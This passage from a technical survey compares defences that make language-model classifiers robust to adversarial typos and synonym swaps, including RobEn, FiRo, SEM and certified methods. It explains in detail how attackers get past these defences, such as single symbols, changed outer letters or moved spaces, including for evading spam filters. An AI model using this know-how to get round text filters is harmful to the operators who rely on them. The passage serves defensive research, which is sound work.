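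76.1 − (76.1 − 71.3)p = 76.1 − 4.8p

The two are equal at p = 10.1/74.8, or about 13.5%. If attackers send more than that share of the inputs, RobEn is the better choice. The threshold is lower for tasks where encoding reduces clean accuracy only a little (about 5% for MRPC) and higher where it reduces it more (about 20% for MNLI). Compared with the typo corrector, RobEn's threshold is only about 5.5%, because the two have similar accuracy on clean text.

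These thresholds would be higher for careless typists, who do not look for the most harmful typo. The beam search queries the classifier hundreds of times, so the thresholds would also be higher for an attacker who cannot do that.

### Attackers who may edit only a few words

Limiting the number of words the attacker may edit hardly helps RobEn. With agglomerative clusters, editing four words is enough to cause the entire loss from instability, which averages 4.8 points. Jones and colleagues found that four edits were enough on each of the six datasets.

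By contrast, a second edit lowered the accuracy of BERT without an encoder from 45.8% to 24.6% in the film-review experiments of Pruthi and colleagues. When Jones and colleagues let the attacker edit every word, their own BERT classifier, also without an encoder, had 8.7% accuracy.

A test with few edits can make a defence look much stronger than it is. On 200 pairs from MRPC, Pruthi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84.0% for BERT with the neutral-word corrector on clean text and 82.5% after either one or two edits. Jones and colleagues trained the same kind of corrector for the same task but allowed one edit in every word, and accuracy fell to 30.1%, even though their search tried far fewer typos per word.

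### Scrambled letters

Jones and colleagues tested their separate encoder for words with scrambled interior letters on the same six tasks. For plain BERT, they again used a beam search, with five random letter orders per word.

| Task | Plain BERT, standard | Plain BERT, attack | RobEn, standard and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 28.1% | 93.2% |
| MRPC | 87.7% | 15.9% | 87.7% |
| QQP | 91.2% | 33.0% | 86.9% |
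| MNLI | 84.3% | 4.9% | 75.9% |
| QNLI | 88.9% | 6.2% | 83.4% |
| RTE | 71.1% | 5.8% | 61.4% |
| Average | 86.2% | 15.7% | 81.4% |

Scrambling never changes a word's token, so instability causes no loss, and the whole 4.8-point drop from plain BERT comes from the encoding. That is less than half the loss from encoding under one-edit typos, because far fewer words have to share a token.

Protecting against scrambling barely lowers accuracy on SST-2 and MRPC. The largest losses are on MNLI (8.4 points) and RTE (9.7 points), which also lost the most under one-edit typos. RobEn still scores 61.4% on RTE, well above the 52.7% from always giving the same answer. Its poor RTE result under one-edit typos therefore comes from the coarse, unstable clusters used for that attack, not from a general failure of encoded text on this task.

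### Earlier defences on film reviews

Of the six tasks, only SST-2 had published results for both main earlier approaches, typo correction and interval bound propagation. The figures come from different attacks and classifiers, so comparing them requires care.

| Defence | Classifier | What the attacker may do | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobEn, agglomerative | BERT | one edit in every word | 83.1% | 80.7% (exact) |
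| Typo corrector, Pruthi and colleagues | BERT | one edit in one word | 88.3% | 75.0% (exact) |
| Typo corrector, Pruthi and colleagues | BERT | one edit in each of two words | 88.3% | 68.0% (upper bound) |
| Adversarial training, Huang and colleagues | small network | replace up to three letters | 79.0% | 25.8% (exact) |
| Interval training, Huang and colleagues | small network | replace up to three letters | 74.2% | 73.1% (exact) |

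The corrector's accuracy of 75.0% is exact because Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed single edit. Their attacker was much weaker than RobEn's. It could not edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters, and it could replace a letter only with one next to it on the keyboard. RobEn's attacker can make every edit theirs could, so against the weaker attacker RobEn's accuracy would be between 80.7% and its standard accuracy of 83.1%, which is 5.7 to 8.1 points higher than the corrector's.

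Part of this lead may come from the training data. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT only on whole sentences and reached 90.3% without a defence. Jones and colleagues reached 93.8% with the GLUE version of the dataset, which adds many labelled phrases. The corrector also keeps more accuracy on clean reviews, so someone who expects rare and light attacks might still prefer it.

Jones and colleagues mistakenly cite a robust accuracy of 74.9% for the interval method. Huang and colleagues measured that figure as the attack accuracy of their network with adversarial training, which has no guarantee. The correct figure, for their network with interval training, is 73.1%. The correction increases RobEn's lead over certified training from 5.8 to 7.6 points.

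RobEn has that lead because it uses BERT. With ordinary training, the small network of Huang and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 79.8%, and making it robust lowered that by 6.7 points. RobEn's accuracy fell by 13.1 points against its own, much larger attack, but only from 93.8% to 80.7%, which is still slightly higher than the small network's accuracy on clean text. Jones and colleagues likewise credit RobEn's high standard accuracy to the fact that an encoder works with any classifier. They believed this accuracy was the best at the time for any method with a guarantee.

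The RobEn paper also states that RobEn outperforms earlier methods on those methods' own, smaller attacks. The claim is right for the typo corrector but does not follow for the interval method. Huang and colleagues, who used the interval method, let the attacker replace the first letter of a word, and one of the harmful edits they found turned "choose your reaction" into "choose tour reaction". RobEn's rules forbid that edit, so its 80.7% does not account for it. The interval guarantee, in turn, does not cover insertions, deletions, or sentences with a typo in every word.

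## Later encoders that use context or merge synonyms

About two thirds of RobEn's accuracy loss occurs on correctly spelled text, because the encoder merges words regardless of the words around them. Jones and colleagues saw no basic conflict between context and robust encodings, and they suggested stable encoders that use context for future work. FiRo, which Nguyen and Chen introduced in 2023, uses context but has no robustness guarantee.

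### How FiRo chooses a word

FiRo (short for "Fidelity-Robustness") rewrites a text before the classifier receives it. It processes each word in four steps:

1. It turns the word into a vector by joining the learned vector of the first letter, that of the last letter, and the average of the vectors of the interior letters. As in the typo corrector from Pruthi and colleagues, the order of the interior letters makes no difference.
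2. It mixes in the two neighbouring words. If hᵢ is the vector of word i, the new vector is αhᵢ + ½(1 − α)(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ₊₁). FiRo learns the weight α during training. At α = 0.6, for example, the word itself would count for 60% and each neighbour for 20%.
3. It lists all vocabulary words within one edit of the typed string. The vocabulary is the same as RobEn's, with 100,000 words, but each list has fewer than 100.
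4. It compares the mixed vector with a learned vector for each listed word and outputs the word that fits best.

RobEn has to treat the typo "brid" the same way everywhere. FiRo can choose "bird" in "the brid sang" and "braid" in "her brid unravelled" if it has learned which neighbouring words go with each. Only the words directly next to the typo affect the choice.

FiRo preserves more of the text partly because it uses context and partly because it centres each list on the typed string, which avoids chains of shared typos. RobEn turned "minor" into "mother" in the news item about Alex Trebek, but FiRo cannot, because the two words are more than one edit apart. If an attacker makes one typo in a vocabulary word, the original word is always on the list, since a single edit undoes the typo.

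To isolate the effect of context, Nguyen and Chen removed the second step, and average accuracy on the six GLUE tasks fell. They also replaced the fixed average with self-attention, which BERT uses to compute how much each word draws on the others. This made FiRo less robust, whether attention covered the whole sentence or only the neighbouring words. They explain that with attention over the whole sentence, a typo in one word can affect the output at every position. With attention over the neighbours, a typo can distort the attention weights so that the word no longer draws on its neighbours.

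### Robustness and fidelity on random typos

Nguyen and Chen measured how well several preprocessors keep typos together and how much of the text they preserve. For each GLUE input, they made ten copies with more and more random typos, then ran the original and the copies through the preprocessor. If Z is the collection of outputs,

robustness = (|Z| + 1 − number of different outputs) / |Z|

Fidelity is the average share of output words that match the word at the same position in the clean text. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

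| Preprocessor | Robustness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| RobEn, agglomerative clusters | 0.931 | 0.678 |
| Typo corrector that marks unknown words | 0.811 | 0.863 |
| FiRo | 0.962 | 0.910 |

These robustness scores correspond to an average of about 1.8 different outputs among the 11 for each input with RobEn, 3.1 with the corrector and 1.4 with FiRo. The fidelity scores mean that RobEn changes about one word in three and FiRo about one in eleven.

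FiRo scores better on both measures, but its robustness score comes from a small random sample of typos, so it is not a certificate. In the earlier example, only "ways" led to a different token out of the 77 typos of "was". If all typos were equally likely, a random typo would miss it 76 times out of 77, but an attacker would look for it. The score also doesn't account for what the classifier does with the different outputs. Like stability, it is perfect for an encoder that always gives the same output, so it means little without fidelity.

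### FiRo and RobEn under attack

Nguyen and Chen compared the two methods using the same six GLUE tasks, classifier and kind of beam search as Jones and colleagues. They let the attacker edit up to seven words and tested two kinds of attacker.

The first kind of attacker cannot query the defended system, so it searches for harmful typos on an ordinary BERT classifier and then uses them against the defended one. FiRo was more accurate than RobEn against this attacker.

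The second kind can query the defended system without limit. When BERT had trained on the preprocessed text, FiRo did better if the attacker edited at most three words, and RobEn did better if it edited more. When BERT had trained on ordinary text, FiRo did better for up to five edited words. This fits the finding that edits after the fourth do no further damage to RobEn, whereas they probably continue to harm FiRo.

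FiRo has the higher robustness score, but RobEn leads at high noise, which shows the limits of the sampled scores. The comparison may also overstate FiRo's robustness, because beam search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy and there is no exact figure for FiRo. Nguyen and Chen tested at most seven edited words, while RobEn's guarantee covers a typo in every word.

FiRo's advantage in fidelity matters most in tasks that depend on exact words, such as named-entity recognition, where a program marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Nguyen and Chen tested this on CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for the task, with an attacker who could not query the defended system. FiRo found more of the names than every other method at every noise level from zero to seven edited words. It also had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of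 marked names that are correct. RobEn did poorly, as one would expect, because it can replace a name with an unrelated word, such as "Trebek" with "think".

FiRo, which was trained only on artificial typos, also partly transfers to real typing errors. On 53,154 samples of typos people made in public code repositories, it had an F1 score of 0.487 for correcting words, compared with 0.302 for the better of two versions of the earlier typo corrector.

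### What context does to certification

RobEn's check is exact because each token depends on one word. In FiRo, the output at position i depends on three:

zᵢ = e(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁)

A typo can therefore change the output for its own word and both neighbours, so an attacker who edits b words can change up to 3b output words, compared with b tokens in RobEn.

Listing the possible outputs for one position also takes more work. In "the movie was miserable", the output for "was" depends on which versions of "movie", "was" and "miserable" the attacker types, so there are 182 × 78 × 390 = 5,536,440 combinations. All four positions together require 6,688,344 evaluations, while RobEn needs 728 lookups.

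Combining the possible outputs for each position no longer gives the exact encoding set. Suppose FiRo changes "movie" to "move" only when the attacker misspells "was" as "waas", and changes "miserable" to "miserably" only when the attacker misspells it as "wis". The attacker can cause either change but not both, because "was" cannot become both typos at once. The combined set still includes sentences with both changes. If the classifier is right on every sentence in this set, the input is safe. But an input can also be safe when the check fails, because the classifier may be wrong only on sentences the attacker cannot produce. The check therefore gives only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

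An exact check is still possible in principle, because FiRo looks only one word to each side. A program could build the output sequences from left to right and record, for each one, which versions of the last two input words could have produced it. This record is enough to find the next output word and rule out impossible combinations. For "was" and "miserable", there are at most 78 × 390 = 30,420 pairs to track. The method would be practical only if real sentences have few different output sequences, and random samples cannot establish that. Pruthi and colleagues' typo corrector reads the whole sentence at once, so tracking the last two words would not be enough.

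No published work appears to certify a context-using encoder, whether with this method or another. Nguyen and Chen report only accuracy under particular attacks.

### Retraining, and models used as they are

Nguyen and Chen say that RobEn changes so many words that a classifier trained on ordinary text would not work on its output, so they trained BERT on encoded text when testing RobEn.

The need to train on encoded text is a serious obstacle for large language models. Many developers use such a model through a provider's interface and cannot change its weights. Those who can would have to pay to train each new model this way. Without that training, the model would receive text in which about a third of the words are wrong, so its answers might be stable but often incorrect. The problem is worse for translation and summarisation, which Nguyen and Chen mention as tasks that need the exact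 wording.

FiRo outputs nearly normal text, so the classifier doesn't need retraining. On FiRo's output, BERT trained on ordinary text was about as accurate as BERT trained on that output. FiRo is therefore the more natural choice for a model used without retraining, although Nguyen and Chen tested it only with BERT.

*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) also avoids retraining the classifier, but does so by replacing its tokenizer and table of token vectors with a small network that reads letters. The network learns to split text where the original tokenizer would and to produce the vectors that the original table would give for the correct spelling. It was trained on 64,000 sentences from books, some with typos.

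They compared it with RobEn on 500 test examples from each of five review datasets. Their attack selects up to ten words that are typical of the predicted class and tries up to four random typos on each. The table gives accuracy on clean text, then accuracy under this attack.

| Dataset | Plain BERT | RobEn, agglomerative | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences, 2 classes) | 91.4% / 42.2% | 75.8% / 72.6% | 86.2% / 57.0% |
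| SST-5 (sentences, 5 classes) | 56.2% / 5.8% | 41.0% / 34.6% | 51.6% / 10.8% |
| IMDb (film reviews, 2 classes) | 88.0% / 60.6% | 78.6% / 72.0% | 86.8% / 70.6% |
| Yelp-2 (business reviews, 2 classes) | 95.2% / 71.2% | 90.4% / 86.4% | 95.2% / 88.6% |
| Yelp-5 (business reviews, 5 classes) | 61.8% / 27.2% | 52.4% / 42.6% | 60.0% / 40.8% |

MockingBERT is more accurate than RobEn on clean text in all five datasets. Under attack, RobEn is much more accurate on single sentences, but the two score within about two points of each other on whole reviews. Ten typos leave most of a long review intact, which probably helps MockingBERT. The attack is also weak, with at most 40 queries per text, so a more thorough search might widen RobEn's lead.

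Google's text encoder RETVec also gives similar vectors to similar spellings. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with only 230,000 parameters that turns the first 16 characters of a word into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it on words from 157 languages, with up to a quarter of a word's characters mistyped, to give each typo a vector close to the original word's. When one word in five had a typo, classifiers trained from scratch on these vectors were up to 15% more resilient than those with other encoders.

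Neither MockingBERT nor RETVec allows a check like RobEn's, because a typo's vector is close but not identical to the correct word's.

### Merging synonyms instead of typos

An attacker can also change a classifier's answer by replacing words with synonyms. Jones and colleagues wrote that their framework extends easily to such attacks. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) presents an encoder that defends against them, the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM).

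SEM starts from a table of word vectors in which words with similar meanings are close together. Unlike ordinary word vectors, these keep opposites such as "good" and "bad" apart. It counts as synonyms of a word its ten nearest neighbours, provided they are less than 0.5 away. It then goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word:

1. If the word already has a code, skip it.
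2. Otherwise, if any of its synonyms has a code, give the word the code of the closest one. If none has, use the word itself as a new code.
3. Give the same code to all of its synonyms that do not have one yet.

As with RobEn, developers put the encoder in front of an unchanged network and train on encoded text.

Synonyms form chains just as typos do. In an invented example, suppose the only pairs close enough to count as synonyms are "nice" and "pleasant", "pleasant" and "agreeable", and "agreeable" and "willing", and that "nice" and "willing" are the most frequent of the four words. SEM first gives "nice" and "pleasant" the code "nice". It then reaches "willing", whose only synonym, "agreeable", has no code yet, and gives both words the code "willing". "Pleasant" and "agreeable" now have different codes, so an attacker can change the encoding by swapping one for the other. Merging all four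 words would prevent this, but the classifier could then no longer distinguish "nice" from "willing".

Wang and colleagues tested SEM on long film reviews (IMDb), and on news articles (AG's News) and questions and answers (Yahoo! Answers), both sorted by topic. They ran three synonym attacks on samples of 200 examples. The table shows the results for BERT, including its lowest accuracy across the three attacks.

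| Dataset | Plain BERT, clean | Plain BERT, attack | SEM, clean | SEM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 92.3% | 24.5% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| AG's News | 94.6% | 58.5% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7% | 15.7% | 76.2% | 66.4% |

SEM lowers accuracy on clean text by only 0.5 to 2.8 points, while RobEn lowers it by an average of 10.1 points on GLUE. Merging words with similar meanings should do less damage than merging "minor" with "mother". SEM's test tasks are also easier to solve from altered text. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words in AG's News articles with random words, the accuracy of a small network fell by only 2.4%. They take this as evidence that losing fine distinctions between synonyms hardly matters, but the test provides little evidence about tasks such as natural language inference, where one word can decide the answer. *BERT is Robust! A Case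 Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) accepts that SEM works well but objects that it limits what the network can express.

Interval bound propagation did better than SEM under attack in most cases when the classifier was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words. On AG's News, interval bound propagation kept at least 85% accuracy, while SEM kept about 80%. SEM usually did better with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word.

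Wang and colleagues offer no guarantee for SEM, and their results under attack are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. But SEM replaces each word separately and has a finite set of codes, so RobEn's exact check would work for any agreed list of synonyms. Long reviews might have too many encodings to check, however.

Allowed substitutions are harder to define for synonyms than for typos. A rule such as "one edit inside each word" determines which strings are allowed, but no comparable rule determines which words have the same meaning. In their tests, Wang and colleagues took the attackers' synonyms from the word vectors that SEM uses. A real attacker could use a different thesaurus and choose words from other clusters. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, make the same objection to most certified defences, which assume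 that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to build a new encoder directly on RobEn or SEM. Sperduti and Moreo found that research on misspellings declined as large language models spread, and that new methods for handling misspellings became especially rare. They think this is probably because experiments with such models are expensive. The method in their survey most similar to RobEn is perhaps BE-sort, from 2021, which puts the interior letters of each word in alphabetical order, as RobEn's key for scrambled letters does. Word vectors trained on text sorted this way did almost as well on 17 standard tests as vectors trained on ordinary text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* applied the same sorting to BERT in 2025.

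Two papers from 2026 share parts of the idea. *Kronecker Embeddings* builds a language model's token vectors from the tokens' spelling, so a typo changes only part of a vector. Typos shifted the model's next-token predictions 7.6% less than they did with an ordinary subword tokenizer, a modest gain. *The Signal in the Noise* puts a fixed correction step in front of a biomedical abstract classifier trained only on clean text. It tests this step on random errors like those from scanned documents, not on typos chosen by an attacker.

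Research on guarantees has mostly moved from merging words to other methods. Bouri and Saoud train a network to limit how much its output can change when its input changes. For each input number, they compute the most that each class score can change per unit of change in that number. If a score can rise by at most 0.2 per unit, and the allowed synonyms change the input by at most 1.5 units in total, the score can rise by at most 0.3. They report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDb, about 16.7% better than interval bound propagation.

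*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits how quickly these effects can change, and reports gains in certified accuracy of up to 23.4% over earlier methods. Its formula adds a second term to the old bound, which makes the bound looser for any given network, so the gain must come from the smoother networks that this training produces. The paper develops the method for convolutional and recurrent networks, not for transformers such as BERT.

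Randomized smoothing is the approach best suited to large language models. It classifies many randomly altered versions of a text and takes a majority vote, without retraining the model or needing access to its weights. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older form of the method that hides random words. Suppose a text has 20 words and each version shows only two of them. Changing one word can affect only the 10% of versions that show it. Each affected version can move a vote from the winning class to its rival, which reduces the lead by two votes, so the result is safe if the winning class leads by more than 20 percentage points.

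The required lead grows quickly with the number of changed words. For four words it is about 74 points, and for six it exceeds 100, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough. CluCERT is meant to improve on such limits by replacing the hidden words with synonyms and discarding versions whose meaning has changed too much. Its certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty, because only a sample of the possible versions can be tested. They apply to a shortened text containing only the words a language model ranked as most important.

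*AdaptDel* (2025) uses randomized smoothing to certify answers against a limited number of inserted, deleted or substituted tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues similarly limit the total number of changed characters in a text. RobEn's guarantee does not limit the total number of changes across the text.

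## Edits that the guarantee does not cover

RobEn's certificate covers a typo in every word of a text, but only if each typo follows the rules of the attack. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of breaking those rules.

### The 2024 test

They trained BERT on SST-2 film reviews encoded with agglomerative clusters. It classified 83.94% of unmodified sentences correctly, close to the 83.1% that Jones and colleagues had measured. The attacker could insert, delete or replace up to ten characters per sentence. In the restricted version of the test, it also had to follow five rules:

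- Edit each word at most once.
- Keep the first character of each word.
- Keep the last character of each word.
- Leave words of fewer than four characters alone.
- Use only lowercase English letters.

The attack overturned 0.96% of the classifier's correct answers when it had to follow all five rules, and 100% when it did not. These percentages are consistent with a test on the 872 sentences of SST-2's development set, of which the classifier got 732 right. In that case, the restricted attack overturned 7 of the 732 correct answers.

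Abad Rocamora and colleagues also lifted the rules one at a time. They ran the same tests on BERT combined with a typo corrector, and this system had a standard accuracy of 88.53%. Attack accuracy in the table is standard accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

| Rule lifted | RobEn: answers overturned | RobEn: attack accuracy | Corrector: answers overturned | Corrector: attack accuracy |
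|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96% | 83.1% | 70.34% | 26.3% |
| No edits to short words | 0.96% | 83.1% | 74.61% | 22.5% |
| One edit per word | 5.46% | 79.4% | 74.09% | 22.9% |
| Last letter fixed | 71.72% | 23.7% | 93.91% | 5.4% |
| First letter fixed | 88.93% | 9.3% | 98.58% | 1.3% |
| Lowercase letters only | 98.09% | 1.6% | 99.22% | 0.7% |
| All five | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With all the rules in place, RobEn did far better than the corrector. It beat undefended BERT, which lost 96.65% of its correct answers, by an even wider margin. Lifting any one of the last three rules in the table removed most of RobEn's protection.

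In RobEn's attack, Jones and colleagues let the attacker edit short words such as "the" and "was". Lifting the rule about short words therefore only brings the test closer to the typo set that the certificate already covers, and it did not change the result.

The 0.96% figure is lower than the true worst case. When Jones and colleagues checked every encoding, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 80.7%, so allowed typos could overturn 2.9% of the correct answers. The restricted attacker in the 2024 test could not swap neighbouring letters, because a swap counts as two edits to the same word. A search can also miss harmful typos.

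The 5.46% for repeated edits may also be too low. One edit inside a word usually leaves its token unchanged, so an attacker who adds edits one by one cannot tell from the classifier's output where a second edit would help. But two edits can turn "movie" into "mxvqe", which is probably not a typo of any vocabulary word, so the encoder would replace it with the "out of vocabulary" token.

The unrestricted attack defeated RobEn completely, but it also overturned every correct answer of BERT without a defence, changing 1.47 characters per sentence on average. A faster version of the attack overturned 95.47% of the correct answers of Llama 2-Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, changing 2.55 characters on average.

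### Why a single forbidden edit is so effective

All the words in a RobEn cluster share a first letter and a last letter, and a typo gets the token of a word with the same first and last letters as the typo. Changing the first or last letter of a vocabulary word therefore always changes its token. For example, a reader will recognise "the novie was miserable" as a sentence about a film, but "novie" cannot get the token of "movie". It is one allowed edit away from "novice", and none of its possible sources begins with "m".

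One symbol is enough to hide a word from the classifier completely, while a human can still read it. For example, the attack rules never produce "mov#e", so it is in no vocabulary word's typo set and gets the "out of vocabulary" token, which BERT receives as its mask token. The test sentences average about 106 characters, or perhaps 20 words, so an attacker with ten edits can hide many of the words that carry the reviewer's opinion.

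The result for "lowercase letters only" probably combines two kinds of edit. Without this rule, the attacker could use any character in the dataset, presumably including the space. The 98.09% figure therefore does not separate the damage caused by symbols from the damage caused by moved word boundaries, although the first problem is much easier to fix.

### The charge of false security

Abad Rocamora and colleagues concluded from their 2024 results that typo correctors and robust encodings give a false sense of robustness. Researchers had come to regard character-level attacks as easy to defend against, partly because of these defences, and had turned their attention to attacks that replace whole words.

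The successful attacks do not contradict the certificate, which guarantees only that no typo in a defined set changes the answer. The attacks used edits outside that set. Jones and colleagues describe their 71.3% average as accuracy against all typos "in the family considered", and give "th movie as miserable" as an example of a sentence the attacker may not produce.

The criticism applies more strongly to how people use the method. The operator of a spam filter cannot make spammers keep the first letter of each word. If the filter's certificate covers 80.7% of reviews or messages but a single symbol per word defeats it, the certified figure is a poor guide to how the filter will perform against someone determined to evade it. The figure is more informative when something else limits the errors, such as when the typos come from careless typing inside words.

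Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend adversarial training as an alternative. BERT trained this way had a standard accuracy of 87.20% on SST-2. An attacker who could change one character anywhere overturned 20.34% of its correct answers, compared with 64.02% for ordinary BERT, so accuracy under attack rose from about 33% to 69%.

This improves robustness to edits that RobEn's guarantee does not cover, and it loses less standard accuracy. But the test allowed only one changed character, used the same attack as the training, and gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

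### Are the restrictions realistic?

Jones and colleagues justify the fixed outer letters by citing a 1976 thesis by Graham Rawlinson and a 2003 web page by Matt Davis on how people read words with scrambled letters. Nguyen and Chen describe this literature as divided. In their account, Rawlinson and a 2002 study by Perea and Rosa suggest that scrambled interior letters do not affect readers, while Davis and a 2006 study by Rayner and colleagues found that swapped letters sometimes stop people from understanding a text.

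Even the more favourable studies would justify only part of the rule. Evidence that people can read words with intact outer letters doesn't show that changing those letters makes words unreadable. For example, "Th movie as miserable" is easy to understand. The research also concerns reordered letters, whereas RobEn's attacker may insert, delete and substitute letters too, which can turn one word into another.

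The restriction to lowercase letters fits ordinary typing errors better than it fits deliberate or playful spelling. Nguyen and Chen list real-world spellings that one-edit typos do not cover, including "b4" for "before", "gr8" for "great", "R34D1NG" for "reading" and stretched words such as "COOOOL". They also point out that typing errors in public code repositories are more varied than single edits.

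The ban on moving spaces is the hardest restriction to defend. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call it unrealistic because earlier attacks on commercial systems inserted spaces into words. People also leave out or misplace spaces by accident.

Some restriction may be justified because an unrestricted attacker can change what a text means. Inserting an "l" before "awful" gives "lawful", and replacing the "d" in "dull" with an "f" gives "full". Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that changing one word's meaning is acceptable if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. They measure this with the cosine similarity between vectors for the original and altered sentences, which averaged 0.88 for the unrestricted attack on RobEn and 0.92 for the restricted one. These values suggest that most of each sentence survived, but film reviews with opposite verdicts can also have similar vectors.

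On balance, RobEn's typo set is too narrow for a hostile setting because it keeps each word's first and last letters fixed and excludes symbols and spaces. In another respect the set is unusually broad, since it allows a typo in every word and few attackers would misspell them all.

### What a wider typo set would cost

No published experiment appears to measure how much adding these edits to RobEn's typo set would hurt performance. The estimates below are inferences from how the encoder works.

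Allowing typos to change a word's first or last letter would make typo sets larger. A five-letter word such as "movie" would have 286 versions instead of 182. A more serious problem would be the new edges in the typo graph, which joins words that share a typo. The graph currently joins two words only if they have the same first and last letters. Without this restriction, any two two-letter words would share a typo, made from the first letter of one and the second letter of the other. For example, "at" and "in" can both become "an". To make two-letter words fully stable, the encoder would have to give "at", "in", "no", "he", "we" and "up" the same token.

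Longer words would soon join them, as this chain from "fun" to "bad" shows.

| Words | Shared typo | Edit to the first word | Edit to the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| fun, in | un | delete "f" | change "i" to "u" |
| in, at | an | change "i" to "a" | change "t" to "n" |
| at, bad | ad | change "t" to "d" | delete "b" |

An encoding that treats "fun" and "bad" as the same word would be of little use for classifying film reviews. The cluster containing these words would also include "not", because deleting its last letter gives "no".

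Agglomerative clustering would avoid many of these merges, because combining such common words loses too much fidelity. The words would then be unstable. An attacker could turn "at" into "an", "as", "it", "hat" or "cat", each of which might have its own token. Five short words in a sentence with ten possible tokens each would alone produce 100,000 encodings, ten times the limit that Jones and colleagues set for the exact check.

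A compromise would be to cover changes to the first and last letters only in long words. "Niserable" resembles few words other than "miserable", so covering it would probably add few edges. The certificate would then protect many of the words that express a review's opinion, but it still wouldn't cover these changes in short words such as "bad" and "not".

Symbols inside words are much easier to cover. Suppose the encoder first replaces every symbol with the same placeholder, "#", and each word's typo set also includes the versions with one "#" inserted inside the word or substituted for an interior letter. "Mov#e" is then a typo of both "movie" and "move", but an edge already joins these two words because they are one allowed edit apart.

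If two words made up of letters share a typo containing "#", one allowed edit turns either word into the other, because they are identical except at the position of the "#", where each has either one letter or none. Covering one symbol per word therefore adds no edges to the typo graph, so the connected components stay the same. It also adds nothing to the encoding sets of vocabulary words in agglomerative clusters, because "mov#e" gets the token of a word that the attacker could already have typed.

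This argument works only for a single symbol inside a word. In "@wful", the symbol hides the first letter, which brings back the problem of free outer letters. Words with several symbols would need a table of look-alikes that turns "3" into "e", "4" into "a" and "1" into "i" before the lookup. It would restore "R34D1NG", but "1" can also stand for "l", and no table of similar shapes will turn "gr8" into "great". The exact check still works as long as the table is fixed and the encoder applies it to each word separately.

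Edits to spaces are harder to cover because the encoder handles each word separately. For example, a space inserted into "miserable" can split it into "mis" and "erable". Since "erable" is one substitution away from "enable", it may be assigned the same token as "enable". The split also changes the number of tokens, so the encoding set is no longer a single product over the original words.

An exact check might still be possible for a very small number of added or deleted spaces. A sentence of 20 five-letter words has 80 places inside words to add a space and 19 existing spaces to delete, so one edit can produce 99 other divisions into words. A program could compute the encodings of each division separately, which would take roughly a hundred times the usual computation. Two edits would produce nearly 5,000 divisions, and allowing up to one new space in every word would produce 5^20, or about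 95 trillion.

The classifier would also have to answer correctly for all of these divisions, although many would contain fragments with misleading tokens. An encoder could try to repair the boundaries first, but it would have to look at neighbouring words to do so. A typo in one word could then affect the tokens of others, as in FiRo.

### Typos that change the correct answer

RobEn's rules also permit some edits that they should arguably exclude. Nguyen and Chen note that an attack is a fair test only if the altered text keeps the original's correct label. Changing "Tom" to "Tim" in their inference example breaks this condition, because the two sentences probably no longer contradict each other. Numbers have a similar problem because the attacker may delete any interior character, which can change "a fine of 100 dollars" to "a fine of 10 dollars".

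The reading research does not apply to these edits. A reader can mentally correct "mvie" because it is not a word, but nothing in "Tim" or "10" shows that the writer meant something else.

Robust accuracy rewards wrong answers in such cases, because it requires the original label for every version of the text. Suppose one classifier answers "contradiction" for the sentence about Tom and "neutral" for the one about Tim. It is right both times but counts as not robust. A second classifier that answers "contradiction" both times is wrong about Tim, but counts as robust if it also withstands the other typos. An encoder that gives both names the same token forces the classifier to give both sentences the same answer. Robust accuracy can therefore make RobEn look better than it is on inference tasks, and make a classifier that correctly changes its answer look worse.

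Removing real words from the typo sets would fix the scoring but not the encoder. "Tom" and "Tim" would still share typos that are not words, such as "Txm", so the encoder would have to merge the names or leave at least one of them unstable. There may be no right answer for "Txm", since a human reader couldn't tell which name the writer meant.

The more typos a text contains, the more likely it is that its correct label has changed. Nguyen and Chen therefore tested texts with no more than seven edited words, and they advise caution in interpreting results at high noise levels. RobEn's attacker, by contrast, may edit every word. The original label of a film review will normally still be correct after such edits, but in natural language inference, keeping the same answer is a much less reliable goal.

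### Guarantees that limit the number of edits

Other methods certify a small number of edits of any kind, so they cover edits to outer letters, symbols and spaces, which RobEn leaves out. They differ in whether they count edits by character or by word. The table shows how each approach counts the edits in five altered versions of "the movie was miserable".

| Altered sentence | In RobEn's typo set? | Character edits | Word edits |
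|---|---|---|---|
| thae mvie wis misreable | yes | 5 | 4 |
| th movie as miserable | no | 2 | 2 |
| the mov1e was miserable | no | 1 | 1 |
| the mov ie was miserable | no | 1 | 2 |
| the movie was not miserable | no | 4 | 1 |

RobEn's guarantee covers only the first sentence and a guarantee for two edits covers only the second, so neither kind of guarantee includes the other.

LipsLev, a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one text into another. Training limits how much each edit can reduce the winning class's lead over its rivals. If the lead is 2.5 and one edit can reduce it by at most 1, two edits cannot change the answer. The method needs only one run of the classifier, which took about 0.01 seconds per news article, compared with 29 seconds for trying every single-character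 edit.

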